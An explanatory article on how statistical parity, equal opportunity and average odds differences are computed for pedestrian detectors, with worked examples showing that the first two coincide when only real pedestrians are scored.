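# Group fairness metrics for pedestrian detection: statistical parity, equal opportunity and average odds

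## How a pedestrian detector's hits and misses are counted

A pedestrian detector is a program that takes an image of a street and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each of which should enclose one person, with a confidence score for each box. Automated cars run such detectors on images from their cameras, and a car may not brake for a person its detector has missed. Researchers have therefore asked whether detectors miss children more often than adults, or differ in how often they miss women and men, or people with darker and lighter skin. They have borrowed group fairness metrics from machine learning, which compare a program's error rates between groups of people. The three in common use are statistical parity difference, equal opportunity difference and average odds difference.

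All three metrics suit a program that answers yes or no about each case on a list, but a pedestrian detector has no such list. It proposes places where a person might be, and researchers then decide which proposals were right and which people it missed. They follow a more or less standard procedure, and the numbers in a fairness audit depend on its details.

### From boxes to counts

Much of the procedure comes from *Pedestrian Detection*, by Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, which compared sixteen detectors on several datasets, including video filmed from a car around Los Angeles. The evaluator starts with the detector's boxes and the ground-truth boxes that human annotators have drawn around the real pedestrians. A ground-truth box covers the whole body, so where a parked car hides someone's legs, the annotator has to estimate where the feet are.

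Detectors tend to produce several boxes for the same person. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression merges or drops boxes that overlap heavily, and the evaluator scores the remaining boxes.

The evaluator first picks a confidence threshold and discards every box that scores below it. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors at thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the threshold removes both false alarms and correct detections, so all the later counts depend on it.

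Next the evaluator sorts the surviving boxes from most to least confident and works down the list. (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, describe the sort as ascending; the usual order is descending, and it decides which of two rival boxes gets the credit.) For each box the evaluator looks for a ground-truth box that it overlaps well enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU:

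IoU = area the two boxes share ÷ area they cover together

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. The usual threshold for a match is 0.5. Some authors require at least 0.5 and others more than 0.5, but the difference should rarely change a result. Dollár and colleagues varied the threshold and found that their results hardly changed as long as it stayed below about 0.6. Above that, miss rates rose quickly because the detectors did not place their boxes precisely enough.

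A detection that passes the test is a true positive, and the ground-truth box it matches can't be matched again. If a detection overlaps several people enough to pass, it matches the one with the highest IoU. A second detection of the same person is a false positive, and so is a detection that matches nobody. After all detections have been checked, every unmatched ground-truth box is a false negative, or miss.

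This matching is "greedy", meaning the evaluator never revises an earlier pairing. In a dense crowd, a different pairing might have matched more people, though Dollár and colleagues judged the effect minor in practice. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant that picks the competing box with the greatest overlap instead of the one with the highest score. When two boxes compete for one isolated pedestrian, both rules give the same totals and differ only in which box counts as false.

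### One image, worked through

An example image shows an adult 100 pixels tall, an adult 80 pixels tall and a child 60 pixels tall. A typical box in the Los Angeles data is about 0.41 times as wide as it is high, so the boxes around these pedestrians would be 41, 33 and 25 pixels wide. The detector returns six boxes, and the evaluator sets the confidence threshold at 0.25.

| Confidence score | Where the box lies | IoU with that person | Result |
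|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | taller adult | 0.72 | true positive |
| 0.88 | shorter adult | 0.83 | true positive |
| 0.80 | taller adult, again | 0.61 | false positive |
| 0.70 | child | 0.43 | false positive |
| 0.40 | lamp post | none | false positive |
| 0.10 | bush | none | discarded before matching |

The first box is the same size as the taller adult's ground-truth box but sits 5 pixels too far right and 5 too low. The two boxes overlap in a rectangle of 36 by 95, or 3,420 pixels. Each box has an area of 4,100 pixels, so together they cover 4,100 + 4,100 − 3,420 = 4,780 pixels. The IoU is 3,420 ÷ 4,780, or about 0.72, so the detection counts as a hit.

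The fourth box is the right size for the child but lies 10 pixels too far to one side. It overlaps the child's box by 15 by 60 pixels, or 900, and the two boxes together cover 1,500 + 1,500 − 900 = 2,100, so the IoU is 0.43. The evaluator records a false positive for the box and a miss for the child, although anyone looking at the picture would probably say the detector had noticed somebody there.

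The duplicate on the taller adult is also 10 pixels off to one side, and its IoU is 0.61. It would have counted as a hit if a better box had not come first. So an error of a given number of pixels lowers a small person's IoU more than a large person's. A detector's placement errors may well be smaller for smaller people, so this does not yet show that children are at a disadvantage. But a recorded miss can come from a badly placed box as well as from no box at all.

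The totals for the image are two true positives, one miss and three false positives. Three rates follow from them:

- True-positive rate (TPR) = true positives ÷ (true positives + misses) = 2/3
- Miss rate (MR) = misses ÷ (true positives + misses) = 1/3, which is always 1 − TPR
- False positives per image = false positives ÷ number of images = 3

On a real dataset the evaluator adds up the counts over all the images before dividing.

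The miss rate in a fairness metric is normally measured at one confidence threshold, but benchmark tables often use the term for an average over several. Dollár and colleagues summarised each detector by its log-average miss rate. They adjusted the confidence threshold to reach nine levels of false positives per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, and averaged the nine miss rates. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) gives the formula for this average as a geometric mean. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) labels the log-average figure simply "MR".

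Feifel and colleagues sort false positives like those in the table into scale errors (a box centred on a person but of the wrong size), localization errors (a box near a person but out of place) and ghost detections (a box unrelated to any pedestrian). By their definitions, the duplicate and the child's box are localization errors and the lamp post is a ghost detection. They argue that ghost detections disrupt driving most, since a car that brakes for a duplicate box is still braking for a real pedestrian. The ordinary count gives all three types the same weight.

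A detector has no count of true negatives, the cases a yes-or-no classifier correctly turns down, because nobody can list all the places where it rightly drew no box. Pathiraja and colleagues treat the quantity as undefined for detectors. Researchers using an older style of evaluation did have a list of negatives, because they tested a classifier on cropped windows, some with a person in them and some without. Dollár and colleagues found that results on cropped windows correlated only weakly with results on full images, and recommended scoring full images.

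### Which pedestrians count

Evaluators seldom score everyone the annotators marked. When Dollár and colleagues scored everyone in the Los Angeles data, many of whom were tiny or mostly hidden, the best of their sixteen detectors had a log-average miss rate of 83%. The lowest miss rate was 51% when they scored only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with no more than 35% of the body hidden. They called this the "reasonable" setting and used it throughout, and it became the usual benchmark. The people who remain after such exclusions are the scored set.

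Papers define the "reasonable" subset differently. Zhang and colleagues kept the limits of 50 pixels and 35%, while *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* uses the name for people over 40 pixels tall and less than 40% hidden. Khoshkdahan and colleagues scored pedestrians taller than 60 pixels. Miss rates measured on different sets of pedestrians are not directly comparable, even for the same detector.

A minimum height in pixels also excludes people according to both their distance and their real height. For the camera in Los Angeles, a person's height in pixels is roughly 1,000 times their real height divided by their distance. A 1.8-metre adult therefore drops below 50 pixels at about 36 metres, and a 1.2-metre child at about 24 metres. Between those distances, the adult is scored but a child walking alongside is not. Other things being equal, the scored children are therefore nearer to the camera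 on average than the scored adults. If nearer people are easier to detect, this would tend to inflate the detector's measured performance on children.

The distance also depends on the camera. Feifel and colleagues calculate that in the images behind the CityPersons benchmark, a pedestrian 22 metres away, roughly the stopping distance they allow for a car at 30 km/h, is about 190 pixels tall. At that scale, a pedestrian at the 50-pixel limit is more than 80 metres away. Their objection to the reasonable subset, however, is that it can leave out people close to the car. In one scene they show, the rule excludes a pedestrian standing directly in front of the vehicle but counts people farther away, so a low miss rate on this subset is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

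Dollár and colleagues mark an excluded pedestrian's ground-truth box as "ignore" rather than deleting it. The detector need not find an ignored person, and a box that matches one counts as neither a true positive nor an error. Suppose the example image also contains an excluded adult, far away and 40 pixels tall, and the detector draws a box 48 pixels tall around that person. The totals don't change, because the detection matches an ignored box. If the evaluator had deleted the adult's ground-truth box, the detection would have matched nobody and counted as a false positive.

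Matching to ignored boxes is deliberately lenient. The evaluator divides the shared area by the area of the detection alone, and any number of detections may match the same ignored box. This lets annotators draw one large box around a crowd when they cannot tell individuals apart. A detection can match an ignored box only if it matches no scored pedestrian. Evaluators also drop detections far outside the size range before matching. With a 50-pixel limit, Dollár and colleagues discard those under 40 pixels, so the 48-pixel box in the example remains and must be handled by the ignore rule.

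Zhang and colleagues count about 13,000 ignore regions in CityPersons, alongside about 35,000 annotated persons. The regions include posters, statues and reflections in shop windows. The evaluation also ignores cyclists and people who are sitting down.

Some of these exclusions matter for fairness. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* labels wheelchair users as riders, along with cyclists and people on scooters, and its pedestrian evaluation ignores such neighbouring classes by default. A detector could therefore miss every wheelchair user in the images without changing its pedestrian miss rate.

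### Adding the groups

To compare groups, an auditor also needs a group label for each scored pedestrian. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, had people label pedestrians in street images as male or female and as adult or child. Khoshkdahan and colleagues derived labels for posture and viewing angle from existing annotations. The auditor does the matching as before, then splits the true positives and misses by label. In the example, the detector found both scored adults and missed the only child, so the miss rate is 0 for adults and 1 for children. Three pedestrians are too few to support any conclusion about the detector.

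The three false positives cannot be divided by group in this way, because the labels belong to the ground-truth boxes. A detector's box has a position and a score but no age or sex. Assigning the misplaced box to the children and the duplicate to the adults would require a rule that the standard procedure does not contain, and the box on the lamp post would still have no group because there is no person there to label.

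## The three fairness metrics for ordinary yes-or-no classifiers

Researchers devised statistical parity difference, equal opportunity difference and average odds difference for data in which each case has a group, a true label and a prediction. When a lender tests a program for screening loan applicants, for example, every wrong decision concerns an applicant who belongs to a group. A pedestrian detector can also mistake a lamp post for a pedestrian, and that error has no group.

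A usually denotes the group, Y the true label and Ŷ (read "Y-hat") the prediction. In the loan case, Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and Ŷ = 1 if the classifier approves the loan. The value 1 has to stand for the favourable outcome. If the lender coded default as 1 instead, the true-positive rate would be the share of defaulters the classifier correctly identified, and comparing that rate between groups would not show how the classifier treats people who repay.

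A = 1 marks the privileged group and A = 0 the unprivileged group. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), which introduced IBM's open-source toolkit AIF360, defines the privileged group as the one that has historically had a systematic advantage. This group depends on the data, so the paper treats men as privileged in a dataset on income and women as privileged in one on criminal reoffending, where the favourable outcome is not to have reoffended.

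Suppose a lender tests a classifier on 100 older applicants, the privileged group, and 100 younger ones.

| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 72 | 40 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 8 | 10 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 4 | 15 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 16 | 35 |
| Base rate: share who would repay | 0.80 | 0.50 |
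| Share approved | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| True-positive rate (TPR) | 72/80 = 0.90 | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | 4/20 = 0.20 | 15/50 = 0.30 |

Among applicants who would default, the false-positive rate is the share the classifier approves. Its denominator includes true negatives, which a pedestrian detector does not have.

Real lenders rarely know all eight counts. As Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) point out in *Fairness Metrics*, a lender normally lends only to people it expects to repay, so it never finds out how many of the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The example assumes that all 200 applicants received loans and that we know who repaid.

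### Statistical parity difference

Statistical parity difference (SPD) compares how often the two groups receive the favourable prediction, whether or not the prediction is right:

SPD = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The vertical bar means "given". In the example, SPD = 0.55 − 0.76 = −0.21. An SPD of zero means the classifier approves both groups at the same rate, and a negative value means it favours the privileged group. Some auditors divide the two rates instead of subtracting them, and Bellamy and colleagues call this ratio disparate impact. Here it is 0.55 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.72. That would fail the "four-fifths rule" of US anti-discrimination law, under which the ratio should be at least 0.8.

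*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives the formal definition of statistical parity that later authors usually cite. The definition allows any number of possible outcomes, such as several different credit card offers. The bias is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' probabilities of receiving each outcome. If it is no more than ε, the classifier satisfies statistical parity "up to bias ε". For a yes-or-no classifier, the bias is the absolute value of SPD. In our example, the groups differ by 0.21 in approvals and therefore also by 0.21 in refusals, and half the sum is 0.21.

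Dwork and colleagues do not think statistical parity is enough to make a classifier fair. They describe a firm that selects unqualified members of a minority to justify discriminating against the minority later. The firm satisfies parity because its selection rates match. Parity for a whole group also does not guarantee parity for its subgroups. An advertiser could show an advert to equal shares of two groups but choose people likely to be interested from one and people unlikely to be interested from the other. Dwork and colleagues propose treating similar individuals similarly, which requires an agreed measure of how similar two people are for a given task. They admit that this measure is one of the hardest parts of their scheme to justify.

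### Why a perfect classifier can fail

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes two objections to statistical parity. One resembles the case of the unqualified minority candidates, but the problem can arise without bad intentions. A lender with plenty of data on older applicants and almost none on younger ones might approve 50 older people who will all repay, and 50 younger people more or less at random, of whom about 25 will default. SPD is 0, although the classifier is useless for younger applicants.

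The other objection is that even a perfect classifier has a nonzero SPD when the groups' base rates differ. In the example, 80 of the older applicants would repay but only 50 of the younger ones. A classifier that made no mistakes would approve exactly those people, so its SPD would be 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30, which is further from zero than the −0.21 of the flawed classifier in the table. To bring SPD to zero, the lender would have to refuse 30 older applicants who would repay, approve 30 younger ones who would default, or do some of each. Hardt and colleagues argue that a perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory", because its predictions match what happened.

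Base rates differ this much in data that researchers use. When AIF360 calculates SPD from the true labels rather than a classifier's predictions, the result is the difference in base rates. Bellamy and colleagues do this for a census dataset in which the favourable label is an income above $50,000, and get −0.1974 for women compared with men. A classifier that predicted every label in that dataset correctly would have the same SPD, and an auditor who looked only at SPD might report it as biased against women.

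I would not conclude from this that SPD is a useless metric, since the objection takes the true labels at face value.

 

*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends statistical parity when flawed or biased measurement makes the labels unreliable. Suppose the lender had recorded late payments as defaults for younger borrowers but not for older ones. A classifier that reproduced those records perfectly would have no errors when scored against them, so any metric based on errors would be zero. SPD would still show the gap in predicted default rates between the two groups, but it would not identify the cause.

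### Equal opportunity and average odds

Hardt and colleagues wanted a criterion that a perfect classifier would always satisfy, so they compared people who have the same true label. Their main criterion, equalized odds, requires the prediction Ŷ to be independent of the group A given the true label Y. If we know whether an applicant would repay a loan, knowing their age group should tell us nothing more about the decision. For a yes-or-no classifier, this means the groups must have equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates.

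Equal opportunity keeps only the requirement on true-positive rates. People who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to, and the criterion places no condition on people who would default. Equal opportunity difference (EOD) measures the departure from it:

EOD = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

The equal opportunity difference (EOD) is the younger group's true-positive rate minus the older group's, so EOD = 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10. Among applicants who would repay, the classifier rejects one in five younger applicants and one in ten older applicants.

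Hardt and colleagues also saw a practical advantage in their approach. It gives a lender a reason to collect better data on the group it currently predicts badly, because better predictions for that group can bring the lender closer to equalized odds. But a classifier can satisfy these metrics without making good predictions. They note that a constant prediction satisfies equalized odds, and a lender that refused everybody would score zero on all three metrics.

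Average odds difference (AOD) combines the two requirements of equalized odds into one number. Bellamy and colleagues define it as the mean of the difference in false-positive rates and the difference in true-positive rates:

AOD = ½ × [(FPR of unprivileged − FPR of privileged) + (TPR of unprivileged − TPR of privileged)]

For the loan classifier, AOD = ½ × [(0.30 − 0.20) + (0.80 − 0.90)] = 0. The same eight counts therefore give an SPD of −0.21, an EOD of −0.10 and an AOD of 0. Such disagreements are easy to overlook because the metrics often move together. Bellamy and colleagues applied several bias-reduction methods to the census data and remarked that the metrics they plotted seemed to be correlated.

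### How base rates connect the metrics

A short identity explains how SPD can be so much larger than the differences in error rates. Everyone the classifier approves is either a true positive or a false positive. In a group of n people with base rate b, there are b × n people who would repay, and the classifier approves a share of them equal to the TPR. There are (1 − b) × n people who would default, and it approves a share of them equal to the FPR. Adding the two and dividing by n gives:

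positive-prediction rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

For the older applicants this is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.76, and for the younger ones 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.55, as in the table.

Garg and colleagues use the identity to work out what happens when a classifier satisfies equalized odds. Both groups then have the same TPR and the same FPR, and subtracting one group's rate from the other's leaves:

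SPD = (TPR − FPR) × (base rate of unprivileged − base rate of privileged)

A classifier can satisfy both equalized odds and statistical parity only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the classifier approves equal shares of the people who would repay and the people who would default, so there is little point in using it.

Suppose the lender improved its classifier so that younger applicants had the same TPR (0.90) and FPR (0.20) as older ones. The lender would make five more loans to younger people who would repay and five fewer to younger people who would default. SPD would still be 0.70 × (−0.30) = −0.21, because the total number of loans to younger people would not change.

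The base rate thus determines how much the TPR and the false-positive rate each contribute to the positive-prediction rate. When the base rate is 1, the false-positive term disappears and the positive-prediction rate equals the TPR, which is why SPD and EOD are equal for pedestrian detectors.

### Signed and absolute averages

The AOD of 0 in the loan example is misleading, because the classifier violates both requirements of equalized odds. Compared with their older counterparts, younger applicants who would repay are less likely to get a loan, and younger applicants who would default are more likely to get one. The differences are −0.10 and +0.10, which average to 0.

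Li and colleagues define AOD with absolute values:

absolute AOD = ½ × (|difference in FPR| + |difference in TPR|)

The absolute version gives ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10 for the same classifier. It is zero only when both differences are zero, so it does test for equalized odds. But because it has no sign, it cannot show which group is worse off.

AIF360 includes both versions. The signed one is `average_odds_difference`, and the absolute one is `average_abs_odds_difference` or, in a newer part of the toolkit, `average_odds_error`. According to the documentation for both versions, "a value of 0 indicates equality of odds", which is wrong for the signed one. Yu (2021) more carefully calls a zero average odds difference a partial or relaxed condition for equalized odds. Every classifier that satisfies equalized odds has a signed AOD of zero, but so do many others. In April 2024 a user complained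 on AIF360's bug tracker that even calling it a relaxation was wrong. That goes a little too far, since the condition is logically a relaxation, though a very loose one.

Signed AOD is the SPD that the classifier would have if half the people in each group would repay (a base rate of 0.5), because the identity would then make each group's approval rate the average of its TPR and FPR. It compares how readily the classifier approves people in each group, and counts a loan to someone who will default as a benefit to that person. A lender might want to know this, but it doesn't show whether the error rates are equal.

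The maintainers of Fairlearn, another open-source fairness library, noticed the cancellation while reviewing a code change, *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*. One was "very surprised" that AIF360 allowed it. Another participant recommended calculating the false-positive and false-negative rates separately, since a single figure can hide a trade-off between them. This seems the better practice wherever both rates are available. Even the average of the absolute gaps is 0.10 both when each rate has a gap of 0.10 and when one has a gap of 0.20 and the other has none. Fairlearn's equalized odds difference is the larger of the two gaps by default, with the mean as an option.

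### Two meanings of "EOD"

The abbreviation EOD means different things in different papers. Li and colleagues use it for equal opportunity difference. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, use it for equalized odds, measured as the larger of the absolute gaps in FPR and TPR, and abbreviate equal opportunity to EOP. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) had already criticized the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*.

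Suppose a classifier's FPR is 0.30 higher for the unprivileged group and its TPR is 0.10 lower. The names and formulas in use give the following values:

| Source | Name of the metric | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | EOD (equal opportunity) | −0.10 |
| Fairlearn | equal opportunity difference | 0.10 |
| Kenfack and colleagues | EOD (equalized odds) | 0.30 |
| AIF360 | average odds difference | +0.10 |
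| Li and colleagues | AOD | 0.20 |

Fairlearn's equal opportunity difference is never negative because the library subtracts the smallest true-positive rate from the largest, regardless of which group is privileged. A negative EOD cannot be the equalized-odds version used by Kenfack and colleagues, but a positive one could be either equal opportunity or equalized odds, and only the formula shows which.

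Confusing the two meanings of EOD can change a result considerably. Kenfack and colleagues tested models on 120 prediction tasks drawn from US census survey data. For TabPFNv2.5, an existing model for tabular data, the average gap was 0.145 for equalized odds and 0.098 for equal opportunity. For the version of their own model with the strongest fairness training, the figures were 0.072 and 0.025. A reader who mistook that version's equalized odds figure for its equal opportunity figure would overstate the gap in true-positive rates almost threefold.

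## Why statistical parity and equal opportunity become the same number

The loan classifier had a statistical parity difference (SPD) of −0.21 and an equal opportunity difference (EOD) of −0.10. For a pedestrian detector scored in the usual way, the two metrics are equal however good or bad the detector is, because of which cases the evaluator counts.

### Translating the symbols

Both metrics use a list of cases, each with a group A, a true label Y and a prediction Ŷ. In a pedestrian audit, the cases are the ground-truth boxes in the scored set.

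| | Loan classifier | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| One case | an applicant | a ground-truth box |
| A = 0 (unprivileged) | younger applicant | child |
| A = 1 (privileged) | older applicant | adult |
| Y = 1 | would repay | the box holds a real pedestrian |
| Y = 0 | would default | never occurs |
| Ŷ = 1 | the lender approves | a detection matches the box |
| Ŷ = 0 | the lender refuses | no detection matches the box |

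Annotators draw ground-truth boxes only around pedestrians, so every true label is 1 and the base rate is 1 in every group. The lamp post from the worked example is a false positive with no ground-truth box, so it is not on the list.

Ŷ also changes meaning. In lending, Ŷ is the program's decision about each applicant. A detector never receives the ground-truth boxes, so the evaluator assigns Ŷ to each box after the matching. The child in the worked example has Ŷ = 0 because the detection was out of place.

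The table also treats detection as the favourable outcome, the counterpart of getting the loan. This is reasonable because a car is more likely to brake for a person its detector has found.

### The proof

Take any group and count its true positives (TP) and misses (FN, for false negatives). The positive-prediction rate divides the true positives by all the group's cases. The true-positive rate (TPR) divides them by the cases whose true label is 1. Here those are the same cases, and each one is either a hit or a miss, so for each group:

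Pr(Ŷ = 1) = TP ÷ (TP + FN) = TPR

SPD is the unprivileged group's positive-prediction rate minus the privileged group's. Replacing each rate with the TPR gives:

SPD = TPR of unprivileged − TPR of privileged = EOD

The miss rate (MR) is 1 − TPR, so the same difference in terms of misses is:

EOD = (1 − MR of unprivileged) − (1 − MR of privileged) = MR of privileged − MR of unprivileged

The two 1s cancel and the order of subtraction reverses.

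A quicker derivation sets the base rate to 1 in the identity for the positive-prediction rate, but it is not quite rigorous. The false-positive rate (FPR) divides by the number of negatives, which is zero here, so the identity multiplies zero by an undefined quantity. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, prove a more general relation between the two metrics, but they assume that every combination of group and label occurs in the data. A list of only real pedestrians breaks that assumption. Counting hits and misses directly avoids the problem.

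The equality is exact in every sample, however small. If the auditor raises the confidence threshold, requires a closer overlap or leaves out short pedestrians, SPD and EOD may change, but by the same amount. The auditor only has to compute both from the same boxes with the same settings.

### The figures for YOLOX

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of *Bias Behind the Wheel*, states that SPD and EOD both express the difference in miss rates, but gives no proof. Its results for YOLOX, a general-purpose object detector, illustrate the equality. Across four sets of street images with 19,524 labelled adults and 591 labelled children, YOLOX missed 12.64% of the adults (about 2,468) and 42.47% of the children (about 251).

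YOLOX therefore found 87.36% of the adults and 57.53% of the children. SPD and EOD are both the children's figure minus the adults', which is 57.53 − 87.36 = −29.83 percentage points. Subtracting the children's miss rate from the adults' gives the same result, 12.64 − 42.47 = −29.83.

This conversion works for differences but not for ratios. YOLOX detected children 0.66 times as often as adults and missed them 3.4 times as often. Faster R-CNN, another detector in the same audit, missed 5.24% of adults and 26.06% of children. It detected children 0.78 times as often as adults and missed them 5.0 times as often, so it looks fairer than YOLOX by the first ratio and less fair by the second. Faster R-CNN missed far fewer people in both groups than YOLOX did, and when the privileged group's miss rate is very small, even a modest gap produces a large ratio. An auditor who reports a ratio should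 state which rates were used to calculate it.

### Reading the sign

With the order of subtraction Li and colleagues use, a negative value means the detector misses the unprivileged group more often. A positive value means it misses the privileged group more often, so the auditor guessed wrong about which group would fare worse, at least for that detector and those images. In daytime images, for example, YOLOX missed 9.73% of men and 9.38% of women. With men as the privileged group, EOD is +0.35 percentage points, though a gap that small could easily be chance.

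Khoshkdahan and colleagues use the name EOD for a subtraction in the other direction:

EOD = MR of minority − MR of majority

They also choose the groups differently. The minority is whichever group is smaller in the data, regardless of which group the detector is likely to perform worse on. For age, this makes little difference beyond reversing the sign, because children are both the smaller group and the one the detectors miss more often.

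For posture, the disadvantaged group can be the larger or the smaller one. Pedestrians with straight elbows make up 74.7% of the data that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used, and the detectors missed them more often than pedestrians with bent elbows. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the average EOD was −4.9 points. Pedestrians standing with their legs together make up 38.9%, and the detectors also missed them more often, but the average EOD was +6.8 points. The signs differ because straight elbows are common and closed legs are less so.

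The results for viewing angle are even easier to misread. The detectors missed pedestrians seen from the side more often than those seen from the front or back. People facing the camera are the largest group and people facing away are the smallest, so comparing front and side views gives +3.0 points, while comparing side and back views gives −6.3. Both values reflect worse detection of people seen from the side, who are often the ones crossing the road.

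*Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (2022), a proposal for certifying AI systems as fair, subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's for SPD but does the reverse for equal opportunity. Applied to a pedestrian detector, those formulas would give two values of equal size and opposite sign.

| Formula | Subtraction | YOLOX, in points |
|---|---|---|
| EOD in Li and colleagues | adults' miss rate − children's miss rate | −29.83 |
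| EOD in Khoshkdahan and colleagues | children's miss rate − adults' miss rate | +29.83 |
| SPD in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* | children's detection rate − adults' detection rate | −29.83 |
| Equal opportunity in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* | adults' detection rate − children's detection rate | +29.83 |

The safest way to read any of these is to look up the two miss rates and see which is larger.

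### What changes when the list includes empty places

The two metrics are equal because every case on the list contains a pedestrian, and they can differ once the list includes places without one. Suppose an evaluator goes back to testing on cropped windows, many of them empty. An empty window has no pedestrian to group by age or sex, so let the groups be two neighbourhoods, with 1,000 windows from each.

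| | Quieter neighbourhood (unprivileged) | Busier neighbourhood (privileged) |
|---|---|---|
| Windows with a pedestrian | 200 | 500 |
| Of these, flagged by the detector | 180 | 450 |
| Empty windows | 800 | 500 |
| Of these, flagged by the detector | 40 | 25 |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share of all windows flagged | 0.22 | 0.475 |

EOD is 0 because the detector finds nine in ten pedestrians in both neighbourhoods. SPD is 0.22 − 0.475 = −0.255 because fewer windows from the quieter neighbourhood contain a pedestrian. An auditor who looked only at SPD might wrongly conclude that the detector performs badly there.

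A formula that Rivas and Frank derive separates the possible sources of such a gap. With b for the base rate, u for the unprivileged group and p for the privileged one, it reads:

SPD = b(u) × EOD + (1 − b(u)) × (FPR(u) − FPR(p)) + (b(u) − b(p)) × (TPR(p) − FPR(p))

The parts come from unequal TPRs, unequal FPRs and unequal base rates, respectively. In the neighbourhood example, the TPR and FPR parts are zero, so the entire SPD is the base-rate part, (0.20 − 0.50) × (0.90 − 0.05) = −0.255.

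The result also depends on how many empty windows the evaluator includes. If the evaluator added 9,000 more from each neighbourhood, and the detector flagged 5% of them as before, the base rates would fall to 0.02 and 0.05 and SPD would shrink to −0.0255, a tenth of its former size, with no change to the detector. If the evaluator removed every empty window instead, SPD would be 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 and would equal EOD again.

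Equal base rates alone do not restore the equality. If both groups have the same base rate p and the same FPR, the formula reduces to:

SPD = p × EOD

The two metrics then have the same sign but different sizes. Suppose the YOLOX audit had included four empty regions for every child and four for every adult, with equal false-positive rates for both groups. The shared base rate would be 0.2. EOD would still be −29.83 points, but SPD would be −5.97 points, one-fifth as large. The two metrics are equal for every possible EOD only when p = 1.

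If the FPRs differ as well, SPD can be zero despite a gap in detection rates. Suppose half the windows in each group contain a pedestrian, and the detector finds 60% of the pedestrians in the unprivileged group and 90% in the privileged group, but raises false alarms on 35% and 5% of their empty windows. The unprivileged group's extra false alarms offset its missed pedestrians, so the detector flags 47.5% of the windows in each group, and SPD is 0 while EOD is −0.30. Rivas and Frank prove that, with both base rates at one half, an SPD of zero is compatible with any EOD from −1 to 1.

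Their experiments show that the metrics can diverge in trained models. They trained classifiers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and limited the gap between men's and women's average predicted scores. They then tested the models on inputs altered to fool them. As they tightened the limit for one type of model, the average SPD shrank from 15.37 points to 0.25. At the loosest limit, the model correctly identified high-earning men more often than high-earning women, by 9.76 points. At the tightest limit, it correctly identified high-earning women more often, by 19.87 points. This reversal occurred in 18 of 24 combinations of model, attack strength and training run. It cannot occur on a list of real pedestrians, where closing one gap closes the other.

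### What follows for an audit

An audit that reports both SPD and EOD for a pedestrian detector reports the same measurement twice. Agreement between two fairness metrics normally provides some information because they could have disagreed. SPD and EOD cannot disagree here, so saying "the detector is unfair on both metrics" exaggerates the evidence. Li and colleagues introduce both metrics but report only EOD in their results, which seems the right choice.

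Readers can use this equality to catch mistakes. If an audit on ground-truth boxes reports different values for SPD and EOD, the difference must come from something other than the detector. The auditor may have subtracted in opposite directions, used different thresholds, or calculated SPD from the true labels, as AIF360 allows. Every ground-truth box has a positive label, so that version of SPD is always 1 − 1 = 0, even for a detector that finds every adult and no children.

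The main objection to statistical parity, which concerns unequal base rates, also doesn't apply here, though it still matters for ordinary classifiers. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) recommend that auditors compare base rates before relying on statistical parity. They give the example of a bank that selects equal shares of two groups of mortgage applicants with unequal base rates. With the same TPR in both groups, the FPR is 0.10 for experienced workers and about 0.26 for young ones.

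*When fairness metrics fail* (2024) notes that nobody can control base rates and that they will often differ between groups in practice. In a pedestrian audit they are equal by construction. A perfect detector finds everyone, so its SPD is zero, whereas a perfect loan classifier had an SPD of −0.30. The criticism that parity lets a lender accept unqualified people from one group doesn't apply either, because everyone on the list should be detected.

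But statistical parity also loses its main practical advantage, which is that it needs no ground truth. Bargh and colleagues attribute its popularity in legal and professional frameworks to this advantage. A bank, for example, can compare approval rates without knowing who would have repaid. For a detector, the auditor cannot calculate SPD until annotators have marked the real pedestrians.

SPD therefore doesn't help when the annotations are biased, which is when *Machine learning fairness notions* recommended it. Suppose the annotators of the YOLOX images had overlooked 50 children in dark clothing, and YOLOX had missed the same 50. The true miss rate for children would be 301 out of 641, or 47.0%, instead of 42.47%. The true gap would be about −34.3 points, but SPD and EOD would both still be −29.83, and someone would have to recheck the images to find the error.

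### When detection is not a benefit

So far we have assumed that people are better off if the detector finds them. Suppose a police force runs YOLOX on street cameras to record who attends a demonstration. The software and the miss rates might be the same as in a car, but many of the people in the images would prefer the detector to miss them.

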